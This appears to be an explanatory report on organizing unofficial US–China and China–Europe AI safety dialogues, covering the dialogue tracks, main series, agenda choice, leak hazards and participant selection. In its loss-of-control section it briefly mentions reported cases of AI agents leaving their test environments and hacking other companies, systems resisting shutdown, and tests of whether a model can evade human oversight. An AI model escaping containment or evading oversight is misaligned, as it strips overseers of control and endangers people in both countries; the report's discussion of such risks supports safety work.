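# Organizing unofficial AI safety dialogues between rival states

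## What are unofficial AI safety dialogues, and who runs them?

Unofficial AI safety dialogues are private meetings in which scientists, former officials and policy experts from states that distrust each other discuss the dangers of advanced AI. The participants do not speak for their governments and cannot commit them to anything. Most publicly documented dialogues bring Chinese experts together with Americans or Europeans. Topics include AI in weapons and nuclear command, terrorists' use of AI models, and the possibility that developers lose control of the systems they build.

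Unofficial dialogues between rival states predate AI. From 1957 the Pugwash Conferences brought scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain together to discuss nuclear arms control, and think tanks and universities have since run similar meetings on subjects such as climate change. Governments use these meetings too, and Sarah Beran, once the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, gives an example in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, a report of September 2026. China broke off military-to-military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. In unofficial meetings, American officials floated ideas about the level at which the talks might resume and the topics they might cover, then took those ideas into formal negotiations. At their 2023 summit, Biden and Xi agreed to restart the talks.

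A government risks little in these dialogues because it can disown anything said or proposed there. R. David Edelman, a former US official who has taken part in one of the AI dialogues for seven years, makes the same point in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He says that experts look for places where the two countries' policies might overlap, and governments take up the results or walk away.

### The three tracks

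Diplomats number these channels by who takes part. Track I means official talks between governments. The first Track I meeting on AI between the US and China took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Its co-chairs included Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, and Seth Center, an acting special envoy of the US State Department, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024).

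Track II dialogues are unofficial talks among people who hold no government office or do not speak for their government. Participants may have close professional contacts with officials, as long as everyone understands that they speak for themselves. The best-documented AI example is the dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, leads the American side. Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) lists a Chinese team of mostly academics and think-tank researchers. The team includes two retired senior colonels and a few members who prefer to stay anonymous.

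Track 1.5 dialogues lie between the two. Serving officials attend, usually in a personal capacity, alongside people from outside government. The Asia Society, an American non-profit, and the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee run a dialogue of this type. About 40 people came to its third meeting, in Beijing on 25 August 2026, including officials from Chinese ministries and local governments, scholars, and American business figures. Global Times (2026) lists AI as one of several subjects, along with trade and political trust.

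These labels fit the Chinese side less well than the American side. CISS is a university institute, but Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry, also commission research from it. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, expect Chinese participants to have closer government connections on average than their American counterparts, and note that the same was true of Soviet scientists at Pugwash. Even participants use the terms loosely. An American veteran of one Track II series, recalling a tense exchange about acceptable error rates in weapons, attributed the offending remark to "a Chinese official". An organizer who invites the same sort of person from each country may therefore get participants from one side who are much closer to their government than those from the other.

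### What an organizer does

The organizer is the institution or person who convenes, funds or manages a dialogue. The facilitator, who chairs or guides the discussion, may be someone else. No published account describes every stage of a single AI dialogue in detail, but records of several series and published advice on organizing dialogues together show fairly well what the work involves.

An organizer usually begins by approaching an institution in the other country, and the two hosts agree on the meeting's purpose. Brookings works with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), and the Asia Society works with the Chinese Communist Party's International Department. The organizer then raises money, chooses participants with the other host, and finds a place both groups can travel to. Brookings and CISS have met in third countries, and online during the pandemic.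 Interpreters have to learn the technical vocabulary. Some organizers also talk to their government in advance. Before a meeting in Thailand in May 2024, for example, the American team met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging-technology offices.

The organizer sets the confidentiality rules for the meeting. Guest and colleagues recommend the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not identify the speaker or anyone else who attended. The facilitator keeps the discussion on topic and may split a deadlocked group into smaller ones. Afterwards, the organizers may issue a readout, a short public account of the meeting, or the participants may endorse a joint statement. Participants who are former officials also brief their old colleagues at home.

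Much of the work happens between meetings. The Brookings–CISS group found that the two sides were using the same words for different things, and set up a working group to write a shared glossary. By February 2023, the Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and they had agreed on a joint interpretation of 25. A year later, at the ninth round in Munich, they were discussing the first six, which included "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". The glossary came out in August 2024, almost five years after the first meeting. Producing something like it requires funding for the work between meetings as well as for the conferences.

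### The main series

The table sets out the main dialogues. A dash marks a detail that the organizers' and reporters' accounts cited in this section leave out.

| Organizers | First meeting | Rounds | Participants | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings Institution and Tsinghua CISS (US–China) | October 2019 | 14 by June 2026 | Experts on technology and national security, former officials, retired officers | Glossary of AI terms; each side's own project reports |
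| Safe AI Forum: International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) | October 2023 | Five | Mainly senior AI scientists from China and the West, with governance experts | Joint statements |
| Military-AI series that met in Thailand in May 2024 (US–China); host not named | AI joined its agenda around 2018 | — | Retired officers, former officials, technical experts | — |
| Tsinghua CISS and Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (China–Europe) | 2024 | Four by the end of 2025 | Experts from think tanks, universities, companies and international organizations | Summary of outcomes, April 2026 |
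| National Committee on U.S.-China Relations: digital economy dialogue | — | — | Former officials and policy experts | — |
| Asia Society and the Communist Party's International Department (Track 1.5) | 2023 | Three by August 2026 | Officials, scholars, business figures | Short Chinese readout |

CISS counts 14 rounds of its dialogue with Brookings in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Earlier counts from both hosts are consistent with this total. CISS reported nine rounds by February 2024, and Kahl told China Daily that there had been 11 over the first five years, with another due in Munich in February 2025. The dialogue group works on AI in national security and has run scenarios of military AI use. Its members see the dialogue as a way to explore questions before governments have fixed their positions.

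While the Brookings group spent years on definitions, IDAIS has issued short public texts under well-known names. The computer scientists Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao head the list of names on its first statement. Its host, the Safe AI Forum, began inside the AI safety research organization FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024. FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* describes the first three meetings, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, in Beijing and in Venice; China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* adds meetings in Shanghai and London. FAR.AI dates the first meeting to 31 October 2023, while ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives 18–20 October. The later date may be when the statement was released.

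The organizer of the series that met in Thailand is the hardest to identify. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, published in May 2024, is based on interviews with Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who asked for anonymity. Neither identifies the host, and they asked the outlet to hold the story until the meeting was over. They said the group began with definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, then moved to standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents, and planned to discuss AI's use in chemical and biological weapons next. In one role-play, an algorithm's error caused one imaginary country's weapon to kill another's pilot. The players realized that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country that owned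 the weapon could show its safety work. The former official thinks the exercise persuaded the Chinese side that general principles were not enough.

CISS also works with Europeans, in partnership with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva organization that mediates in armed conflicts. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes four meetings in which participants first sorted risks into categories, then discussed scenarios such as an AI system mistaking a civilian ship for a military one, and later turned to proposals for confidence-building measures. They suggested inviting defence and foreign ministry officials to future meetings as observers, which would bring the series close to Track 1.5.

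The table is far from complete. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington runs an economic dialogue that includes AI, and Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told NPR that she had attended several Track II discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 alone. The most-cited total comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, reported in September 2026 that it had counted 12 Track II dialogues between China and the West. He doesn't say when Concordia AI made the count or how it decided which dialogues to include, and the total depends a good deal on whether it includes those where AI is only one item on the agenda, as at the Asia Society. The number is therefore only a rough indication of how active the field has become.

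Other pairs of rival states seem to have nothing on this scale. None of these accounts mentions a standing AI dialogue between the United States and Russia, or between India and Pakistan. One may exist but have drawn little notice, since such groups can work quietly, as the Thailand series did. For now, the lessons about organizing AI dialogues come from dialogues with China.

### The official talks

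Unofficial dialogues can only be understood alongside what governments are doing, and official US–China talks on AI have been intermittent. Biden and Xi agreed to hold them at their summit in California in November 2023. The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 but made no decisions and issued no joint statement (China-US Focus, 2024). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes this to mismatched expectations, as the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted relief from export controls. Ryan Hass of Brookings, a former White House official, calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation.

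In November 2024 Biden and Xi nonetheless agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan says that years of quiet Track II work made the agreement possible, while Concordia AI's newsletter attributes it to the Geneva talks (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, 2026). Shanahan took part in the Track II work, so he had good reason to view it favorably. Both explanations could be true, since unofficial talks may have prepared an idea that officials then negotiated.

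The two governments held no further formal talks on AI risk for two years. During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue. The Chinese announcement did not specify the dialogue's scope, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors and expected talks within four to eight weeks. No further progress was made public until September, when the two teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, at the Washington summit, the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The deal also included a channel for AI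 incidents, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

In November, Bessent told a meeting of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the channel would let each side warn the other promptly of serious incidents, and that the two countries expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. This account comes from *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, but Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports the same points and adds that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, around the time of Trump and Xi's third meeting of the year.

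The National Committee, which Bessent chose as his audience, runs Track II dialogues itself. Beran, its incoming president, had said before the Washington summit that the committee would build its next meeting on whatever the two presidents said together. For two years, unofficial groups were the only place where Chinese and American experts could discuss AI risk at any length. Now that an official dialogue is under way, these groups can send their ideas to it, but officials may prefer to do the talking themselves. Some participants already find the Trump administration less engaged with Track II than its predecessors.

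### Where the advice on organizing comes from

There is plenty of advice on organizing such a dialogue but not much research. Experienced practitioners wrote the two standard handbooks, *Conducting Track II Peacemaking* by Heidi and Guy Burgess (2010) and *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* by Peter Jones (2015). Both deal mainly with violent conflict, often between groups within one country, rather than with meetings of computer scientists from two nuclear powers at peace.

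The fullest attempt to adapt this knowledge to AI is the report by Guest, Aird and Heide, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published on 31 October 2023. They focus on dialogues about catastrophic risks from AI systems that do not do what their makers intend. The participants in these dialogues come from at least the United States and China, do not represent governments, and mostly have technical backgrounds in AI. In the table above, only IDAIS comes close to that description. Guest, Aird and Heide expect much of their advice to apply to other types of dialogue, but they say parts of it may fail in talks between governments or talks about deliberate misuse of AI.

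They drew on three kinds of evidence. The first was past events similar to an AI safety dialogue, where people from different countries, ideally countries on bad terms, met to reduce the risks of a powerful technology. In what they call a non-systematic literature search, they found three: Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of recombinant DNA, and a series of cross-cultural workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019. Each is an imperfect match. Pugwash had few Chinese participants and was most successful decades ago. Of the 139 participants at Asilomar, they found only 12 from institutions in countries outside the American alliance system, and six of those were Swiss. The AI workshops did not focus on catastrophic risk.

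The second kind was the Track II literature, chiefly the two handbooks. The authors left out Track 1.5, on which they thought the literature was thinner, and suggested it for future research. The third was their own knowledge of AI governance, though they say they had limited experience of safety dialogues. They are unsure on some points, such as whether organizers should keep participants' names from the public, and whether the handbooks' advice on building trust between facilitators and participants applies to AI at all. They tell organizers to depart from a recommendation wherever its reasoning does not fit the case.

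The report's three cases also leave out the Brookings–CISS dialogue, which was four years old when the report appeared. Its advice therefore draws little on the experience of the group that had by then done the most on AI between the two countries. Fynn Heide, who co-wrote the report, helped develop the first IDAIS meeting, held the month the report appeared, and later co-founded the Safe AI Forum. His involvement connects the advice to practice, but it also means that IDAIS cannot serve as an independent test of it. Most other evidence on AI dialogues has a similar limit, because it comes from people who run them or take part in them. Organizers seldom publish accounts of unproductive meetings, although Hass concedes that some rounds in seven years of talks with CISS felt like no progress at all.

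## What should be on the agenda?

A topic suits an unofficial dialogue if both sides see a danger to themselves in it, unofficial experts can add something that governments lack, and participants can discuss it without revealing sensitive knowledge. Edelman told Brookings that the dialogue with CISS rests on mutual interest, because the two governments do not trust each other. Without that trust, a topic that worries only one side gives the other little reason to take part.

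Narrow topics also work better than broad ones. Guest and colleagues point out that if a meeting covers every harm AI might cause, participants have time for only a superficial look at each.

### Dangers that both sides recognize

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in documents written for domestic readers in each country. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, draft laws, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted each country's domestic position.

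They read every document in its original language and tagged passages by the risk or governance method discussed. This produced 430 quotations, 241 of them Chinese. Two authors then separately graded the overlap on each subject and discussed their disagreements. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that the two sides overlapped but differed in important ways, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings. They did not calculate how often the taggers agreed with one another, so the grades depend on their judgment.

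| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
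| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; legal liability; pilot schemes |

The two sides agree most strongly on fairly ordinary questions of product quality. On the dangers that most AI safety dialogues exist to discuss, they often use the same heading for different concerns. For example, documents from both countries mention AI's possible role in making chemical weapons. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked how much more AI would help an attacker than the internet already does. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked think tank, tested models for hazardous chemicals under "content security", a category that also covered gambling and pornography. An American and a Chinese expert could therefore agree to discuss "testing for chemical risks" when the American means testing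 whether a model makes an attack easier and the Chinese expert means testing whether it produces a forbidden answer. Comparing the two tests would make a good session.

The study is partly out of date because its American half relies heavily on Biden's order, which Donald Trump has since rescinded. Only three of its American documents come from companies. Siddiqui and colleagues also caution that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, one of the dialogues the paper suggests topics for.

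### How priorities differ and change

American documents focused more on AI systems that escape human control or copy themselves, although Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about both. American officials also worried about AI that can carry out cyberattacks on its own, and about US investment that might improve a rival's cyber capabilities. Chinese evaluations focused more on politically sensitive content. Chinese regulators have long paid particular attention to algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, which they treat as a matter of social stability.

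China's idea of AI security can also include independence from foreign technology. Kimmel notes that Xi called in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable", and warns that such words may mean protecting users or protecting a country's own technology from foreign threats. US limits on chip sales make the second meaning more pressing for China, since a country that depends on foreign chips can lose access to them.

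In 2026 both governments showed interest in a narrower danger, the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) trace the renewed push for official talks to 7 April, when the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release the model publicly. In May Bessent spoke about keeping powerful models from non-state actors. Edelman told Brookings that Chinese contacts were among those who had raised concerns about combining AI and biology, and Hass named cyber threats to critical infrastructure as one of the most pressing subjects.

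GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece, finds that four concerns recur across the major powers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. It calls loss of control the most debated and the hardest to define.

The evidence for China's interest is weaker than these accounts suggest, because much of it comes from Americans describing what Chinese counterparts told them. But GCSP also cites a Chinese source, the Shanghai AI Lab, which has worked with Concordia AI on a framework that requires tests for extreme risks before a model's release. Another advantage of putting misuse by non-state actors on the agenda is that participants can discuss it without accusing each other's governments.

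### What unofficial experts can add

Some shared dangers make poor topics for a Track II meeting because only governments can act on them, or because officials are already dealing with them. Edelman says officials don't have time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies of every element of a problem. Outside experts do, and many of the people who understand advanced models work in companies and universities.

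Siddiqui and colleagues would leave governments to discuss tests for capabilities that affect national security, and ways to keep models from non-state actors. Standards bodies would take up reliability and adversarial testing, and industry groups would work on labels that show where content came from. For Track II, they suggest newer ideas on which neither country has a settled practice. Lawyers could compare registration systems for AI models, or rules that apply once a developer uses more than a set amount of computing power. Scientists in a series such as IDAIS could discuss how to use AI systems to test other AI systems.

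A small poll by Kimmel gives organizers another way to sort topics. He asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six people from Track II work or AI safety, to rate twelve topics from 1 to 5, both on their value in reducing serious risks and on the chance that a *governmental* dialogue would make progress on them. Both groups thought cooperation on these issues valuable. But the former officials gave only two topics more than a 50 percent chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic.

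Kimmel found his thirteen respondents through his own contacts and their referrals, and the sample is too small to represent either profession. The gap between the two groups is still useful to an organizer. If former negotiators call a topic important but doubt that governments can make progress, unofficial experts may have room to work on it. They should also ask the former negotiators what would go wrong, since people who have never negotiated with China's government can more easily be optimistic about China.

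The official dialogue will change which topics need unofficial attention. Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that the dialogue is due to cover the testing of advanced models and ways to keep the technology under human judgment. A Track II group that chose "model testing" in general might now repeat what officials are doing. It could contribute more by working out what a particular test should measure and sending its conclusions to both governments.

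### Topics that participants can discuss without leaking

Institutions may refuse to let their researchers attend if they fear a dialogue will help a rival. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, distinguish two hazards. Capability diffusion, which they call proliferation, is the unintended spread of knowledge about building more powerful AI. Unintended disclosure of capabilities happens when a rival learns how advanced a country's AI already is, although that country's government wanted to keep this secret.

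Capability diffusion is hard to avoid entirely because many safety methods also make AI more useful. For instance, developers train models on human feedback to make them easier to steer. A researcher who explained how to do this well would help a rival build safer models, but also more capable products and perhaps more capable weapons.

Participants can reveal secrets without explaining anything technical. If someone mentions that a company has started testing for a particular dangerous skill, listeners may infer that its models are close to acquiring it. A sudden increase in a company's safety measures can give the same impression. Some participants might also reveal secrets on purpose to build trust. A rival could use what it learned to prepare countermeasures or attack a weakness, or it might act more boldly because it had fewer unknowns to fear.

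Guest and Williams are less certain that disclosure would intensify a race to build advanced AI. They cite one mathematical model in which more information about competitors makes a race more dangerous, and another in which this happens only when a small lead greatly improves a competitor's chance of winning.

Their main recommendations concern governance, where people can say a good deal without revealing how a system works.

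| Level | Topics with a low risk of leaks | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave); companies' overall safety frameworks | Details of how a company audits a particular model, which may reveal its design or training data |
| National | Lessons from regulation, such as whether to have one AI regulator or several; risks that a country can manage alone | Ranking risks by what unreleased models can do; explaining a government's AI strategy |
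| International | Risks that need joint action; new institutions or agreements; "red lines" that developers should not cross | Citing experiments on unreleased models to show which dangers are close |

Another suggested topic is how to keep dangerous AI from spreading to third countries. Participants could compare norms for publishing sensitive research, or discuss whether AI needs a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. They should not describe how a company protects its model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned), because a thief could use the details.

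Technical sessions need more care. Guest and Williams favor research that makes AI safer without making it much more useful, and give three examples. Multi-agent safety deals with accidents that arise when AI systems interact, as trading algorithms did in the "flash crash" of 2010. Power aversion means designing systems that do not seek money or influence beyond what a task requires. Anomaly detection means spotting unusual behavior that may signal a fault or misuse.

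They make a similar distinction between tests of dangerous capabilities. Testers often have to work to draw out a model's full abilities, so teaching a rival to test for bioweapons knowledge may also teach it how to extract that knowledge. A test of whether a model can evade its operators' oversight is less useful to an attacker, since few governments want AI that disobeys them. Still, methods for testing whether a model can act alone may help developers build more capable AI agents.

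Even a filter against misuse can raise a political problem. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and few Americans would consider breaking that rule misuse. Guest and Williams advise participants to ask, before sharing a filtering method, what kinds of content the other side would use it to block.

Most of the recommended topics are fairly safe to discuss if participants keep to public information, but the most useful evidence about a new danger may come from an unreleased model. Guest and colleagues also warn against overstating the risk that dialogues will spread AI capabilities. Researchers who want to share a technical idea can already publish it or present it at a conference, and those who think sharing is dangerous will probably stay careful at a dialogue. They add that Americans and Chinese may be especially guarded with each other.

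This reasoning is more convincing for technical methods than for accidental disclosure, because a company can't review casual remarks in advance the way it can review a paper. Guest and colleagues recommend keeping discussions conceptual where possible and setting clear rules against sharing technical details that would speed up AI development. The organizer should also explain these rules to participants' employers, since a company that knows what its staff may discuss has less reason to stop them from attending.

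### Whether to discuss military uses

Guest and colleagues advise organizers not to dwell on military uses of AI, such as cyberattacks or finding submarines. People tend to see national security as zero-sum, whereas an AI accident could harm everyone. Guest and colleagues also fear that talk of powerful AI will make participants want it for their own side. They report that they and people they know have repeatedly seen listeners respond to warnings about large-scale risks partly by becoming more interested in developing AI faster. This evidence is anecdotal, but the hazard is real for a dialogue meant to encourage caution.

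The Brookings–CISS dialogue and the series that met in Thailand, by contrast, both discussed military uses of AI. Some of the gravest dangers come from military use, such as the accidental killing in the Thailand group's role-play, and an organizer who excludes weapons cannot address them. In *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published by Brookings in April 2024, Hass and Kahl list what their group had agreed on by then. Both teams accepted that AI-enabled weapons should follow the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, and should operate under appropriate human oversight. They also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

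Hass and Kahl were describing their own project, and agreement on principles does not show that either military changed its behavior. Still, their account and Kimmel's poll both count against the idea that military topics lead only to rivalry. Former officials in the poll rated nuclear risk as one of the two most workable topics. MacCarthy and Schonander attribute the nuclear result to each government already having its own reasons to keep humans in control, which meant that neither was making a concession.

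The agenda should depend on which danger the organizer wants to reduce. Guest and colleagues had in mind meetings of AI scientists, who may know little about weapons. A day on submarine warfare would take time from the subject they understand. A dialogue about accidental war needs military topics and participants with the background to discuss them. It also needs stricter limits on disclosure, because rivals can use information about military weaknesses directly. The Brookings–CISS group reduced this risk in its early work on terms by comparing definitions that government agencies had already published.

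### Chip controls and model distillation

Two grievances can dominate a meeting on almost any AI topic. Chinese participants may object to US export controls, which restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. Americans may accuse Chinese developers of distillation, training a model on the outputs of someone else's model to copy some of its abilities. Both subjects matter, but participants in an unofficial dialogue can neither lift the controls nor stop companies from distilling models.

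Most advice is to leave export controls out. Kimmel says they belong in the economic channels where officials already discuss them. MacCarthy and Schonander would also exclude Chinese access to the most advanced American models, along with any attempt to make China give up open-source AI, which they think Beijing would see as an effort to hold back its industry. These recommendations are for official talks. Researchers on unofficial dialogues are more cautious. Guest and Williams are unsure whether discussing export controls toward China in Track II talks would be productive. In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, an earlier version of the document study, Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) set aside topics they considered too sensitive or too closely tied to existing tensions.

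Excluding topics can look unfair, however. Kimmel mentions a Chinese state-media article that accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. If an organizer bans talk of chip controls as "political" but allows an hour on distillation as a "safety" problem, Chinese participants have good reason to distrust the agenda. The two hosts should treat both subjects alike, either excluding both or giving each a short session with a fixed end time, and tell participants beforehand which they have chosen. If someone raises an excluded grievance, the facilitator can acknowledge it, refer it to an economic dialogue and return to the question.

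Some topics close to contentious ones are still worth keeping on the agenda. Siddiqui and colleagues found that both countries want to prevent the theft of model weights, so participants could discuss criminals who steal models without debating who has copied whom. Rules that apply above a set amount of computing power are a riskier topic, because discussing how much computing power a model needs can soon lead to arguments about who may buy the chips. The organizer can limit that session to how regulators use such thresholds.

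### Why the hosts agree on the agenda beforehand

The United States and China held official talks in Geneva in May 2024 without first settling what to discuss. The United States sent technical experts and China sent foreign-policy officials, and the conversation moved away from AI risks toward politics and trade, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

American analysts disagree about what the meeting was for. MacCarthy and Schonander say it focused on military applications, while the Carnegie Endowment says the Americans came to discuss the most extreme risks. These accounts are all American, and the Chinese delegation may have thought trade restrictions belonged on the agenda. If so, the two sides could have prepared carefully but for different topics.

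Hass told Brookings that officials should align their agendas and expectations before they meet. Unofficial hosts can do the same in a short written exchange. They should state the question for each session, the expertise each side will bring, the subjects they have excluded and what they hope to produce, which may be only a list of disagreements. They should write it in both languages, because the two sides may understand a word such as "controllable" differently and not discover this until the meeting.

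The hosts who set the agenda should not also decide the answers. Guest and colleagues think dialogues work best when participants feel they are creating the result together, even if the hosts have proposed specific measures.

### An illustration: questions about loss of control

"Loss of control" is a promising subject but too vague to be the title of a session. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes several joint statements that mention it, including a 2024 IDAIS statement and the Bletchley Declaration, which both governments signed in 2023. Such general agreement doesn't settle what participants should discuss for a day. Some may take the phrase to mean a system that resists being switched off, and others a state that cannot govern its own technology.

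An organizer might divide the subject into three questions. They are an illustration and do not come from the agenda of any actual dialogue.

1. *What evidence would show that developers were starting to lose control of an AI system?* Both countries have reason to care, because an AI agent that escapes its operators could attack computers in either. Scientists can add a judgment about whether a reported case shows a system evading control or only a badly designed test. They could start with public reports of the incidents that Kimmel mentions, in which AI agents left their test environment and hacked other companies. The organizer would ask participants not to describe unpublished incidents.

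2. *What access does an independent tester need to judge whether a model can evade human oversight?* A weak test in one country could allow the release of a model that causes harm in the other. Experts can compare what testers need to see with what companies are willing to show them, in more detail than officials are likely to have time for. The discussion would cover standards for testers and leave out techniques that make an AI agent better at acting alone.

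3. *If an AI system escaped from a developer in one country and reached computers in the other, what should the two governments tell each other in the first 72 hours?* Either country could be the source or the victim. Engineers can suggest which facts, sent through the planned incident channel, would help the other side contain the system. The 72-hour limit follows the reporting period that GCSP's article proposes for companies. Participants would discuss an imaginary system and would not describe their own countries' network defenses.

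The organizer would send these questions to the other host as a draft. If Chinese participants thought the question about testers was an attempt to get American inspectors into Chinese companies, the hosts could limit the question to testers from the developer's own country.

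## Who should be invited?

An organizer wants participants who will speak freely and whose views will reach decision-makers, but these are often different people. A retired official with access, the ability to reach decision-makers, may be able to call a minister's adviser the day after a meeting. For that reason, he may hesitate to question government policy in front of foreigners. An independent researcher can question policy freely but may lack access. She may still have standing, a reputation that makes her views count with colleagues and officials at home.

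According to CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty* (2021), John Burton, a former Australian diplomat who developed a new kind of dialogue in the early 1960s, thought it useless to invite officials because they advance and defend positions. But Saunders, Diamond and colleagues observe in *Interactive Conflict Resolution* that unofficial participants with close government ties often talk like the official experts they know or used to be.

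Officials can also ignore free discussion. Harold Saunders, who worked on Henry Kissinger's Middle East diplomacy, recalls that he and his colleagues in government paid minimal attention to the unofficial Arab–Israeli workshops of the 1970s. He later came to think that two decades of such contacts deserved significant credit for the 1993 handshake between Yitzhak Rabin and Yasser Arafat, but he concedes he has no proof.

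Herbert Kelman, a Harvard social psychologist who ran Israeli–Palestinian workshops from 1971, looked for people between these extremes. USIP's handbook *Conducting Track II Peacemaking*, by Heidi and Guy Burgess, lists his participants as parliamentarians, party leaders and activists, journalists, editors, directors of think tanks and politically active scholars. Parliamentarians hold elected office but do not negotiate for a government. Kelman's *Interactive Problem Solving* (1998) explains that influential people can take ideas into political debate and decision-making at home, and that a private meeting lets them talk without committing anyone.

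Such people can pass on ideas by writing and speaking to their own followers, by advising official negotiators, or by becoming negotiators themselves. Kelman believes his workshops helped make the 1993 Oslo Accords possible, partly because they gave each side a group of people who knew how to talk to the other. He is judging his own work, though the handbook says others widely share this view.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) deals with the problem through its timetable. In Beijing in March 2024, scientists and governance experts met alone on the first day and agreed on a statement, then presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second. Participants could speak without officials in the room, and they didn't need personal contacts in government to reach them. The IDAIS website reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this is the organizers'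 own impression and doesn't show that anything changed.

### Selection criteria

The Burgesses suggest choosing individuals for their availability, commitment to working for peace, interpersonal skills, and reputation for being thoughtful, honest and trustworthy. For organizations, they consider how central each one is to the conflict, how well it knows people with the power to change things, how diverse it is, and whether it keeps its promises.

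Guest and colleagues combined the Burgesses' criteria with those in Peter Jones's handbook and adapted them to AI. Participants should understand how hard the problem is, technically and politically, and want to solve it. They should follow the dialogue's rules, get on well with people, and have good connections to the groups the dialogue is meant to influence. They should also be ready to look beyond official positions, a requirement that is not in the Burgesses' list and probably comes from Jones.

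Some of these criteria conflict. The best-connected person on a list may be the least willing to depart from an official position, so it is more realistic to look for all these qualities across a delegation than in every member. Availability also matters. The Brookings–CISS glossary took almost five years, and a famous participant who attends dinners but never comments on drafts is little help with work of that kind.

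The handbook also advises screening people before inviting them. This could be a private conversation about what the candidate wants from the meeting, whom they would tell about it afterwards, and whether they accept the limits on technical detail. Dropping a name at this stage is much easier than withdrawing an invitation.

### How three dialogues differ

The table sorts participants by their main listed post. The IDAIS figures cover people who signed at least one of its first three statements, so they leave out attendees who signed none of them.

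| Dialogue | People | Backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, 2023–24 | 47 signers | 21 scientists at universities and research institutes; 13 people in governance, policy or related fields; 6 from companies or investment firms; 5 staff of the organizing bodies; 2 with no affiliation given |
| Brookings–Tsinghua, February 2025 | Nearly 40 | No full public list; named members include former officials, security scholars, a former military AI tester and a policy director at an AI company |
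| National Committee, October 2025: Chinese side | 16 | 10 from universities and research institutes; 3 from trade associations; 3 from companies or funds |
| National Committee, October 2025: American side | 8 | 4 from companies or funds; 2 from universities; 1 from a trade association; the committee's own president |

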